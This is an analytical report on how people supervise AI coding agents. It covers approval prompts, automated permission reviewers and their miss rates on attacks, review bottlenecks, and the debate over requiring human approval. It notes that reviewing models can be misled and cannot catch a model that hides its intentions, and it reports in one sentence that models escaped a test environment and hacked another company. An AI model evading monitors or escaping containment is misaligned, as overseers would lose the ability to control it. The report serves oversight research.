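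### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that each leaves to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
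| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and can take over any part |
| Consultant | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further | Gives feedback and can pause the work, but can't take it over |
| Approver | Does the research and asks only for things like a password or approval of the report's format | Removes obstacles and approves important actions |
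| Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch |

The agent has the same model and tools in every row. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

The scheme's role names can mislead when applied to coding agents. Someone who approves every command in Claude Code has much tighter control than an "approver", who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something important. Someone who turns off approvals but watches and sends corrections has more control than an "observer", who can only switch the agent off. A user can also change roles within a session, for example by editing a plan closely and then letting the agent carry it out.

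*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five roles to rate companies' agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried the roles in a pilot for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, but participants found them hard to interpret. The researchers replaced them with a scale from close supervision to independent work. On that scale, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. An agent's autonomy therefore seems to depend more on who is using it than on which of these activities it is doing, though most of the variation came from neither.

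### Auto-approval, interruptions and questions in Claude Code

At the time of Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study, Claude Code users approved each action by default but could switch to full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

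The Decoder says experienced users do not intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but even experienced users let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

The most experienced people in this data were unusually heavy users. The analysis covers only accounts created after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February. Reaching 750 sessions in that time would take an average of about five a day. Their habits may be a poor guide to those of a developer who has used Claude Code once a week for a year.

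Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approval reflects steadily growing trust, though it acknowledges that some people may just have changed a default they disliked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Any of these could also lead someone to turn approvals off.

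Claude can also stop a task to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude identify the main reasons people interrupted it and the main reasons it stopped to ask, using samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
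|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other details needed to diagnose a problem | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
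| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

More questions from an agent are useful only if they are the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in their open-source sessions, where users interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). These figures are averages over all tasks, whereas Anthropic found the widest gap between questions and interruptions on the most complex ones, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies may also count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses a Claude Code tool for asking questions, so their count may miss an ordinary reply that ends by asking which option the user prefers. It is unclear how widely Anthropic's result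 holds until someone applies the same definition to both datasets.

### Whether experienced users supervise actively

Anthropic argues that the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions suggests users are actively monitoring the agent in some form. A new user who approves every action can reject a bad one at the prompt, but an experienced user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent. Wu and colleagues' survey gives this some support, since 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%).

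But the interruption rate could rise without anyone watching more closely. Anthropic notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. In its data, people interrupt more often as tasks become more complex. It would be fairer to compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity, but Anthropic's main text doesn't do this.

Longer turns also give people more opportunities to interrupt. If each action has a 0.5% chance of making the user step in, a turn with 10 actions has a 4.9% chance of an interruption, and a turn with 19 actions has a 9.1% chance. Nearly doubling the number of actions per turn would therefore reproduce the whole difference between new and experienced users, even if both groups were equally attentive.

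Some interruptions aren't really supervision, since a user who stops Claude because it is hanging hasn't necessarily noticed a mistake. If experienced users interrupt for the reasons in the table, and in the same proportions, they interrupt to correct Claude or give it missing information in only about three of every 100 turns. Experienced users may also be less patient with a slow agent, which would raise their interruption rate.

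Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence against the idea that people make up for greater autonomy with closer checks. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of safeguards in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample is not representative of all developers.

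Jellyfish Research measures supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a person is active. That share was 30% or less in 9% of ordinary turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns. The measure falls automatically as turns get longer, so these figures don't establish a collapse in supervision. For example, five minutes of activity is half of a ten-minute turn but about 5% of a 94-minute one. Jellyfish also can't distinguish an interruption from a message that gives the agent more context.

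An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. In the 91% of turns without one, some users may have been monitoring carefully while others were away from their desks. To tell these apart, researchers could insert known mistakes into agents' work and record how often experienced and new users interrupt the agents.

### Human involvement on the API

On its API, Anthropic also found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Another is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, although Anthropic can't measure how experienced API users are.

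Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, though that involvement could be much less than approving the action. 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

In manual checks of how Claude classified human involvement, it was nearly always right when it found none, but it sometimes found involvement that wasn't there. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. For example, an automated system might ask Claude to check a customer's message for abuse. The record contains text written by a person, but that person isn't directing the agent. If 60 of every 100 calls involved a person, and Claude identified all 60 but also mislabelled 13 of the other 40, the reported share would be 73%.

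The upper bound covers only human involvement visible in the API record. A customer's employees might later review an agent's drafts in a separate program, and Anthropic can't observe that oversight.

Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher. If an agent makes 99 reversible calls to prepare an email and then sends it, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, even though every run of the task includes one.

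### How often people accept permission requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 announcement put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would accept 97% of them. To measure attention, researchers need to know what people do when a request is dangerous.

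Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when approving each action, using 1,053 paid professional testers. During each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people paying less attention as prompts repeat.

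The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify changing its product. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, also found that people approve many actions they should refuse. Participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 40% of those that went beyond the agent's task. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, which suggests that the approval rate depends heavily on the setting and the kind of action.

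People can avoid prompts by granting permission in advance, but this worked even less well in the experiment. In its initial sample of 94 participants, those who wrote permission rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered prompts. In real use, many people grant very broad permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules allowed almost anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

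Knowing about the risks doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who review less closely may come across more problems, so the survey can't show that awareness makes people less careful.

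Users may read an entire approval prompt without learning what the action will do, because a short command can start a long program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the effects clear. Because the paper examined reported failures, these figures don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

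### Automated checks that answer permission requests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor now offer settings in which a model answers many permission requests in place of the user. The details differ, but the basic process is similar:

1. The software lets routine actions go ahead, such as reading files or working inside a restricted area.
2. A separate model reviews riskier actions, taking into account what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do.
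3. If the model approves, the agent continues without interrupting anyone.
4. If the model refuses, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user.

Claude Code's "auto mode" returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

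*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's system for Codex, in which a model reviews actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by the company's own agents, 9,280 stayed within the restricted area and needed no review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

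OpenAI's post doesn't include a figure for how often people accept requests. The closest is the reviewing model's approval rate, which was 99.1% on real requests from staff. Both companies have published error rates for dangerous actions.

| Company | What the test contained | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first account | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
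| Anthropic, first account | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements to the check | 7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Artificial attacks using hidden instructions | 0.7% |

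Each company chose its own tests, so the rows can't be ranked. The 17% is the only figure based entirely on real mistakes, and it comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic's first check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that Cursor's check blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption, but it gives no error rates.

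In Anthropic's tester study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people caught only six that it had allowed. Combining the two would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%, so these testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. A careful engineer reviewing a change to their own company's database might add much more.

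Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Neither company presents its check as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewing model, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that the check wouldn't protect against a model that deliberately hid its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. These checks move users closer to Feng and colleagues' approver role, because they answer fewer requests and mostly hear from the agent when it can't find an acceptable way forward.

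## Reviewing finished work and the limit of human attention

When people approve fewer of an agent's steps, they have to do more of the checking after the agent finishes. But someone who delegates all day can receive far more finished work than anyone could read. In engineering and research at Anthropic, reading a week of an employee's agent output would take about 424 hours, and a week has only 168. People therefore have to choose what to read and rely on tests, summaries and other agents for the rest.

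### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The 424 hours come from the October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues, who combined employment records, usage logs, calendars and survey answers with 17 interviews. They conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary, explains what the main figures count.

| Result | What it counts |
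|---|---|
| Six agent hours for every employee hour in August 2026, and 19 in the research organisation | Interactive agents and their subagents, without waits of more than 30 minutes. Employee hours are headcount times 40 hours a week |
| About 80% of session time spent waiting for a person | Time that passes in interactive sessions |
| Meta-work up from 10% to 22% | Share of interactive sessions, based on a model's labels for a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries |
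| 5.1 times as many commits per engineer as in December 2025 | Saved sets of changes, whatever their size |

The first ratio depends on the 40-hour week. If staff actually worked 50 hours, it would be 4.8 to one.

Meta-work is the work of managing agents, such as writing skills for them, planning and reviewing their work, and building dashboards to monitor them. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) mentions performance reviews for agents and an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Infrastructure staff had the highest share of meta-work, at 29%.

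Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) mistakenly reports that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. A session can last two minutes or all day, and the logs don't record when a person reads a result in another program, so the actual share of working time could be higher or lower than 22%.

Bot Mutiny also cites a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Anthropic published only totals, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the results.

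### Why adding agents eventually stops helping

A simple model shows how one person's attention can limit many agents. Suppose each agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of review before it can continue, and one person does all the reviewing and nothing else.

| Agents | Minutes of work before each review | Minutes per review | Reviews per hour | Session time spent waiting for the person |
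|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 12 | 20% |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 12 | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 12 | 80% |
| 20, twice as fast | 10 | 5 | 12 | 90% |
| 20, with quicker reviews | 20 | 2.5 | 24 | 60% |

Five agents produce enough work to fill the person's hour with reviewing. Adding 15 more, or making them all twice as fast, only lengthens the review queue, while halving the review time doubles the output.

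The 80% in the fourth row matches Anthropic's figure, but the match doesn't prove that Anthropic's staff are overloaded, since agents also wait while people are at lunch. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an idle agent costs very little.

The interviews are better evidence of strain. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children, one of whom asks for a juice box to be opened as urgently as another asks for help with a bleeding finger. The person supervising the agents has to look at every request to find out which ones matter.

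Staff also have less uninterrupted time for this. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Some of the increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

### How long it would take to read everything

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output. Hochstein lists the results by department:

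| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

The estimate assumes that people read 250 words a minute. For engineering and research, this gives:

424 hours × 60 minutes × 250 words = 6.36 million words

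That is about 8.5 million tokens, or as much as Claude writes in roughly 660 typical Claude Code sessions. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 600,000 words, less than a tenth of the total. With five hours a week for reading, the engineer would get through 1.2%.

The 424 hours are a poor estimate of how long a proper review would take. A reviewer doesn't need to read all of an agent's output, which normally includes commands, failed attempts and drafts that the agent later replaces. The final change to the code may be a few hundred lines. But the estimate also assumes a speed of 250 words a minute, which is comfortable for a news article, and a reviewer looking for a subtle mistake in a contract or a program would read much more slowly. Even if only one word in 20 mattered, reading those words at 250 words a minute would take 21 hours, more than half of a working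 week.

### Tests, summaries and samples

Tests can replace some reading because they check what a program does, whoever wrote it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds. The library booking website from the earlier example could use all of them:

- **End-to-end tests** run the whole system as a user would. The test books a room for 3 pm and confirms that the booking page and the reminder email both show 3 pm.
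- **Property tests** check that a rule holds for many different inputs. The test converts thousands of random booking times to UTC and back, and fails if any of them changes.
- **Differential tests** compare two versions. The test gives the old and new websites the same bookings and lists every difference, so that the developer reads only those.

An agent that misunderstands a task can write the same mistake into both the program and its tests. For example, if a program for a library uses an opening time of 8 am when the library opens at 9, the tests can use the same wrong time and pass, and readers will still arrive to find the library closed. Someone who knows the library has to check the tests' assumptions, but these are usually much shorter than the program.

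Reading summaries saves more time but offers less protection against mistakes. Cutting 6.36 million words to a hundredth of their length would leave just over four hours of reading. But if the agent that did the work also writes the summary, the summary will leave out any mistake the agent didn't notice.

People can also read a random sample of the work in full. Suppose agents make 500 changes in a week and ten of them have a serious fault. A reviewer who reads 50 changes at random, and recognises every fault, will find one on average and has about a one-in-three chance of finding none. Random sampling over several weeks can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how often agents make mistakes, but it is a bad way to stop a particular mistake.

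Reviewing the riskiest changes works better, if someone can identify them. If eight of the ten faults are among the 50 changes that look most dangerous, reading those 50 catches eight and misses two. It therefore makes sense to also read a small random sample of the changes that looked safe.

### Agents that check other agents

The team that builds Claude Code combines most of these methods. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the aim as the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reverts (changes that someone later has to undo). paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's blog post, outlines how a change passes through the process:

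1. Claude runs the tests, and a subagent reviews the change without seeing the earlier conversation.
2. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and only those that survive reach the author.
3. A separate security review can block the change.
4. The automated tests have to pass.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides how much human review the change needs, which can be none.

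InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, a pace no person could match. The Claude Code team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of its code any more.

Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged into its code more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. The team may still have had more reverts to deal with. For example, if it went from 1,000 changes with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, reverts would rise from 50 to 60.

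paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If they have the same blind spots, the second review adds nothing and 20% still get through. In paddo's own logs, a different company's or developer's model wasn't the only possible source of improvement, but a second model did find a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. These were one developer's projects, and another review by Claude might have caught some of the same bugs.

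Having agents criticise each other can also fail because of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for others in the group to handle. Srinivasan and Matthews (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams of agents sometimes behave less safely than a single agent with the same kind of model, and found that this tendency accounted for much of the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety failures affecting the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems or explain them away.

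Making one agent the safety lead, with the job of checking the whole system, reliably made the teams as safe as single agents. So did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements. Neither mutual critique nor a group chat did so reliably. The safety gap between teams and single agents wasn't consistently smaller for more capable models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

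The experiments measured safe behaviour rather than ordinary bugs, so they don't show that Claude Code's review process fails. Its reviewers have specific jobs, so the process is closer to the safety lead than to general mutual critique. The team also has a rule for people, "You land it, you own it", which makes whoever merges a change responsible for it, whether or not they have read it.

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

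Most of the outside evidence on reviewing agents' work comes from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Researchers usually study a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex wrote 21,799 of the pull requests in this subset and Claude Code only 459, so averages across the subset mostly reflect Codex's work.

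| Study | Pull requests covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) | 11,048 closed requests in projects with at least 500 stars | 61% merged |
| *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) | 7,156 closed requests with a review or comment from someone other than the creator | 61.6% accepted for Devin, 68.0% for Copilot and 74.5% for Cursor |
| Abujadallah and colleagues, as cited in *VeeReview* (2026) | Fixes proposed by agents | 46.4% rejected |

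The second study's data run from December 2024 to about the summer of 2025, so these rates come from much weaker models than today's. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) adds that AIDev doesn't distinguish agents that worked alone from agents that a person called on for help.

Reviewers also accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Li and colleagues that found this gap within the same popular projects. Watanabe and colleagues found it too when they compared requests made with Claude Code to human ones from the same authors and projects. The second comparison is more convincing because it rules out the explanation that less skilled developers use agents more.

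A rejected request doesn't necessarily contain bad code, though. Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected requests by hand and found that the main reasons included failing tests, reviewers abandoning the request, and someone else having already made the same change. Hindi and colleagues found that most rejected requests closed without any comments on specific lines. A shortage of reviewers' attention may therefore explain some rejections.

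Limited human attention may also explain some of the acceptances. In the 500-star study, 1,249 of the 11,048 requests had no human comments. The filters in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* kept 47% of Devin's requests and 44% of Copilot's, but at most 10% of Codex's, most likely because few Codex requests had a recorded review from a second person. The developer who asked Codex for the change may still have read it before submitting it.

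Automated reviewers are filling part of this gap. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents.

### How long reviews take

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tried to predict outcomes from what was known when someone opened a pull request, such as its description and size. This information predicted acceptance accurately, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) above 0.95, but it explained only a modest part of the variation in the number of comments and the time to merging. The study suggests that reviewers' availability and each project's habits have more influence on comments and merge time.

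Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard followed 718 firms that use Jellyfish's analytics, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). One junior engineer told them that only one senior colleague could approve changes on a project, and had time to look about once a week. A change that takes ten minutes to read could therefore wait for days.

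After the firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more lines of code but didn't complete significantly more of the tasks in their tracking software. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although the requests were no larger. This suggests that the drafts were worse. If so, hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix the cause. Some firms also introduced stricter approval rules after outages, which could account for part of the increase in requests. The firms also chose when to adopt agents, so the agents may not have caused all of these changes.

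### Agent and human code after review

Acceptance rates don't measure faults that appear later. In Anthropic's staff study, Wilmers and colleagues looked for such faults by comparing agent code and human code that the same person had committed to the same folder in the same month. They checked how much of the code was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed in bug fixes and how often changes were reverted. They also counted signs of untidy work, such as notes to fix something later. According to Park, agent code and human code were deleted and reverted at similar rates.

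This is compatible with the lower acceptance rates on GitHub. The GitHub studies include drafts that reviewers turned down, whereas Anthropic's comparison includes only code that someone had already chosen to commit. Agents could write more bad drafts than people do, and the committed code could still be equally good as long as reviewers catch the bad drafts.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Engineers may keep the hardest parts of a folder for themselves, which would make the agent look better than it is. A fault also can't be fixed until someone notices it, and 90 days may be too short for a rare one to be noticed, especially if nobody fully understands the code. Anthropic acknowledges that more code isn't necessarily better code, but sees no sign that quality has fallen, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese-language report.

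The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, is less reassuring. It describes an irritating fault on Claude's website that affected paying customers and that nobody at Anthropic had noticed. It also reports that Amazon's retail division had a jump in outages caused by its AI agents. Neither example shows how common such problems are, but a count of reverts would miss a fault like the one on Claude's website until someone complained.

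### Whether people keep the skills to review

Reviewing an agent's work takes skills that many people learned by doing the work themselves. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that some of the company's staff worried about losing these skills as they delegated more. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some took this phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only a light check.

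The study calls the problem the "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervision requires the coding skills that may fade with heavy use of AI. One engineer explained that debugging by hand involves reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and that this is how people learn how a system works. Claude goes straight to the fault, so they learn less. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem.

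Others weren't worried. Some said AI helped them learn faster, and one accepted that their skills were fading but expected they could recover them if necessary. A few solved problems without Claude to stay in practice. The answers weren't anonymous, and the most enthusiastic users may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that the concern exists than of how many people share it.

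Later studies have tested parts of the worry. In Anthropic's randomised trial, developers who had used AI did worse on a quiz, which supports the concern about people who are still learning. The company's June 2026 study of Claude Code is more encouraging, because in it understanding the problem mattered more for success than a background in programming. But a session in that study can count as a success even if its code contains the kind of flaw the security engineer noticed.

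Fewer people may also get the chance to learn by doing the work. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between early 2025 and 2026, and hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy. Hochstein warns that if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers. Amazon now requires a senior engineer to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, which ensures experienced review but adds work for the people with the least time to spare.

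## Whether human approval of agent actions should be required

Amazon's sign-off rule applies only to its own finished code. A law or industry standard could go further by requiring a person to approve each action before an agent takes it. Anthropic argues against such a rule. Researchers at Microsoft and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, put more weight on keeping people in control, but neither group asks for approval of every action. The disagreement is mostly about which actions need a person's consent and what should restrain an agent when nobody is watching.

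### The positions of Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues, and Microsoft

In its February 2026 autonomy study, Anthropic argued that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It said rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It also recommended that companies track agents' behaviour after release, give users a reliable way to see what agents are doing, and train models to recognise when they are unsure.

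Anthropic bases its position on its finding that experienced users approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. The study doesn't compare how much harm occurs under each kind of oversight. The sessions were also overwhelmingly software work, which is easier to check than most other work, so a hospital regulator could learn little from these data.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses which path the program takes, and at the third it chooses tools. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

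The researchers examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They found that some benefits grow, such as how much help an agent can give, but that the effects on safety, security and privacy are mainly growing risks. One reason is that developers control which code an agent can run at the first four levels of autonomy, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to do this that nobody foresaw. The analysis draws on earlier research, product descriptions and news reports rather than counts of incidents, so it gives reasons to expect more risk but doesn't measure the increase.

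*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) builds on this analysis and cites research suggesting that people's sense of agency declines as systems become more autonomous.

Which agents a ban would cover depends on the definition of "fully autonomous". In their list of levels, Mitchell and colleagues apply the term to any agent that creates and runs new code, which Claude Code and Codex do every day. Elsewhere they define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to a restricted area. The second definition makes more sense as the basis for a ban. It also brings their position closer to Anthropic's, because they call for reliable override systems, clear limits and ways to verify that agents stay within them.

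Approval prompts cannot stop an agent that acts outside the software that issues them. According to Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, sets rules for how the company's own MAI models should behave. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the main ones for agents:

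- A model never resists interruption, correction or shutdown.
- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model needs new authorisation to continue past it.
- The model brings operations with lasting effects to a person's attention before running them.
- Instructions that the model finds in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems have no authority by default.
- The model fails its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code.

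Gibson (2026) notes in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that any sub-agents must work under limits at least as strict and must also accept shutdown. The third rule comes closest to mandatory approval, but it requires agents only to tell a person about an operation, not to wait for approval.

Microsoft does not yet train its models on the draft. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027, and the company describes the code as a goal rather than a guarantee of how its models behave today. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

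All three companies have a commercial interest in whether approval is required. Anthropic sells agents, and every approval prompt makes them slower to use. Microsoft sells AI to large organisations, which are more likely to buy a product they believe they can control. Hugging Face's interest is less clear. It publishes free software for building agents, including agents that write code, so a strict limit could restrict what people do with its tools. Hennis's publisher sells training in AI governance and benefits when companies take such codes seriously.

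### What research on automation found about human supervisors

Researchers were studying how people supervise machines long before language models existed. Hochstein traces one such field, cognitive systems engineering, to the early 1980s, when computers were taking over control of safety-critical systems. The field's central idea is that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

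The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators with whatever they couldn't automate, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person struggles to keep watching a screen for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, and the skills needed to take over fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

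She also considered a common way to keep operators alert, making them write down instrument readings, and observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People asked to approve an agent's actions can click "yes" in much the same way.

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), 24 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine and corrected faults. The participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They detected 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. In a second experiment, people who had only the engine to watch did well in both conditions, so the poor results came from combining automation of constant reliability with other work. Someone who answers email while an agent runs is in the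 same position.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that announced important events. All the students knew that the instruments were always right, and those with the aid knew that it could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

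Each kind of oversight is prone to one of the two kinds of error. A person who relies on monitoring may miss a problem that the agent doesn't mention, and a person who approves actions may accept a bad one because the agent proposed it. The low rejection rates in Anthropic's test of permission prompts are consistent with people accepting bad actions in this way.

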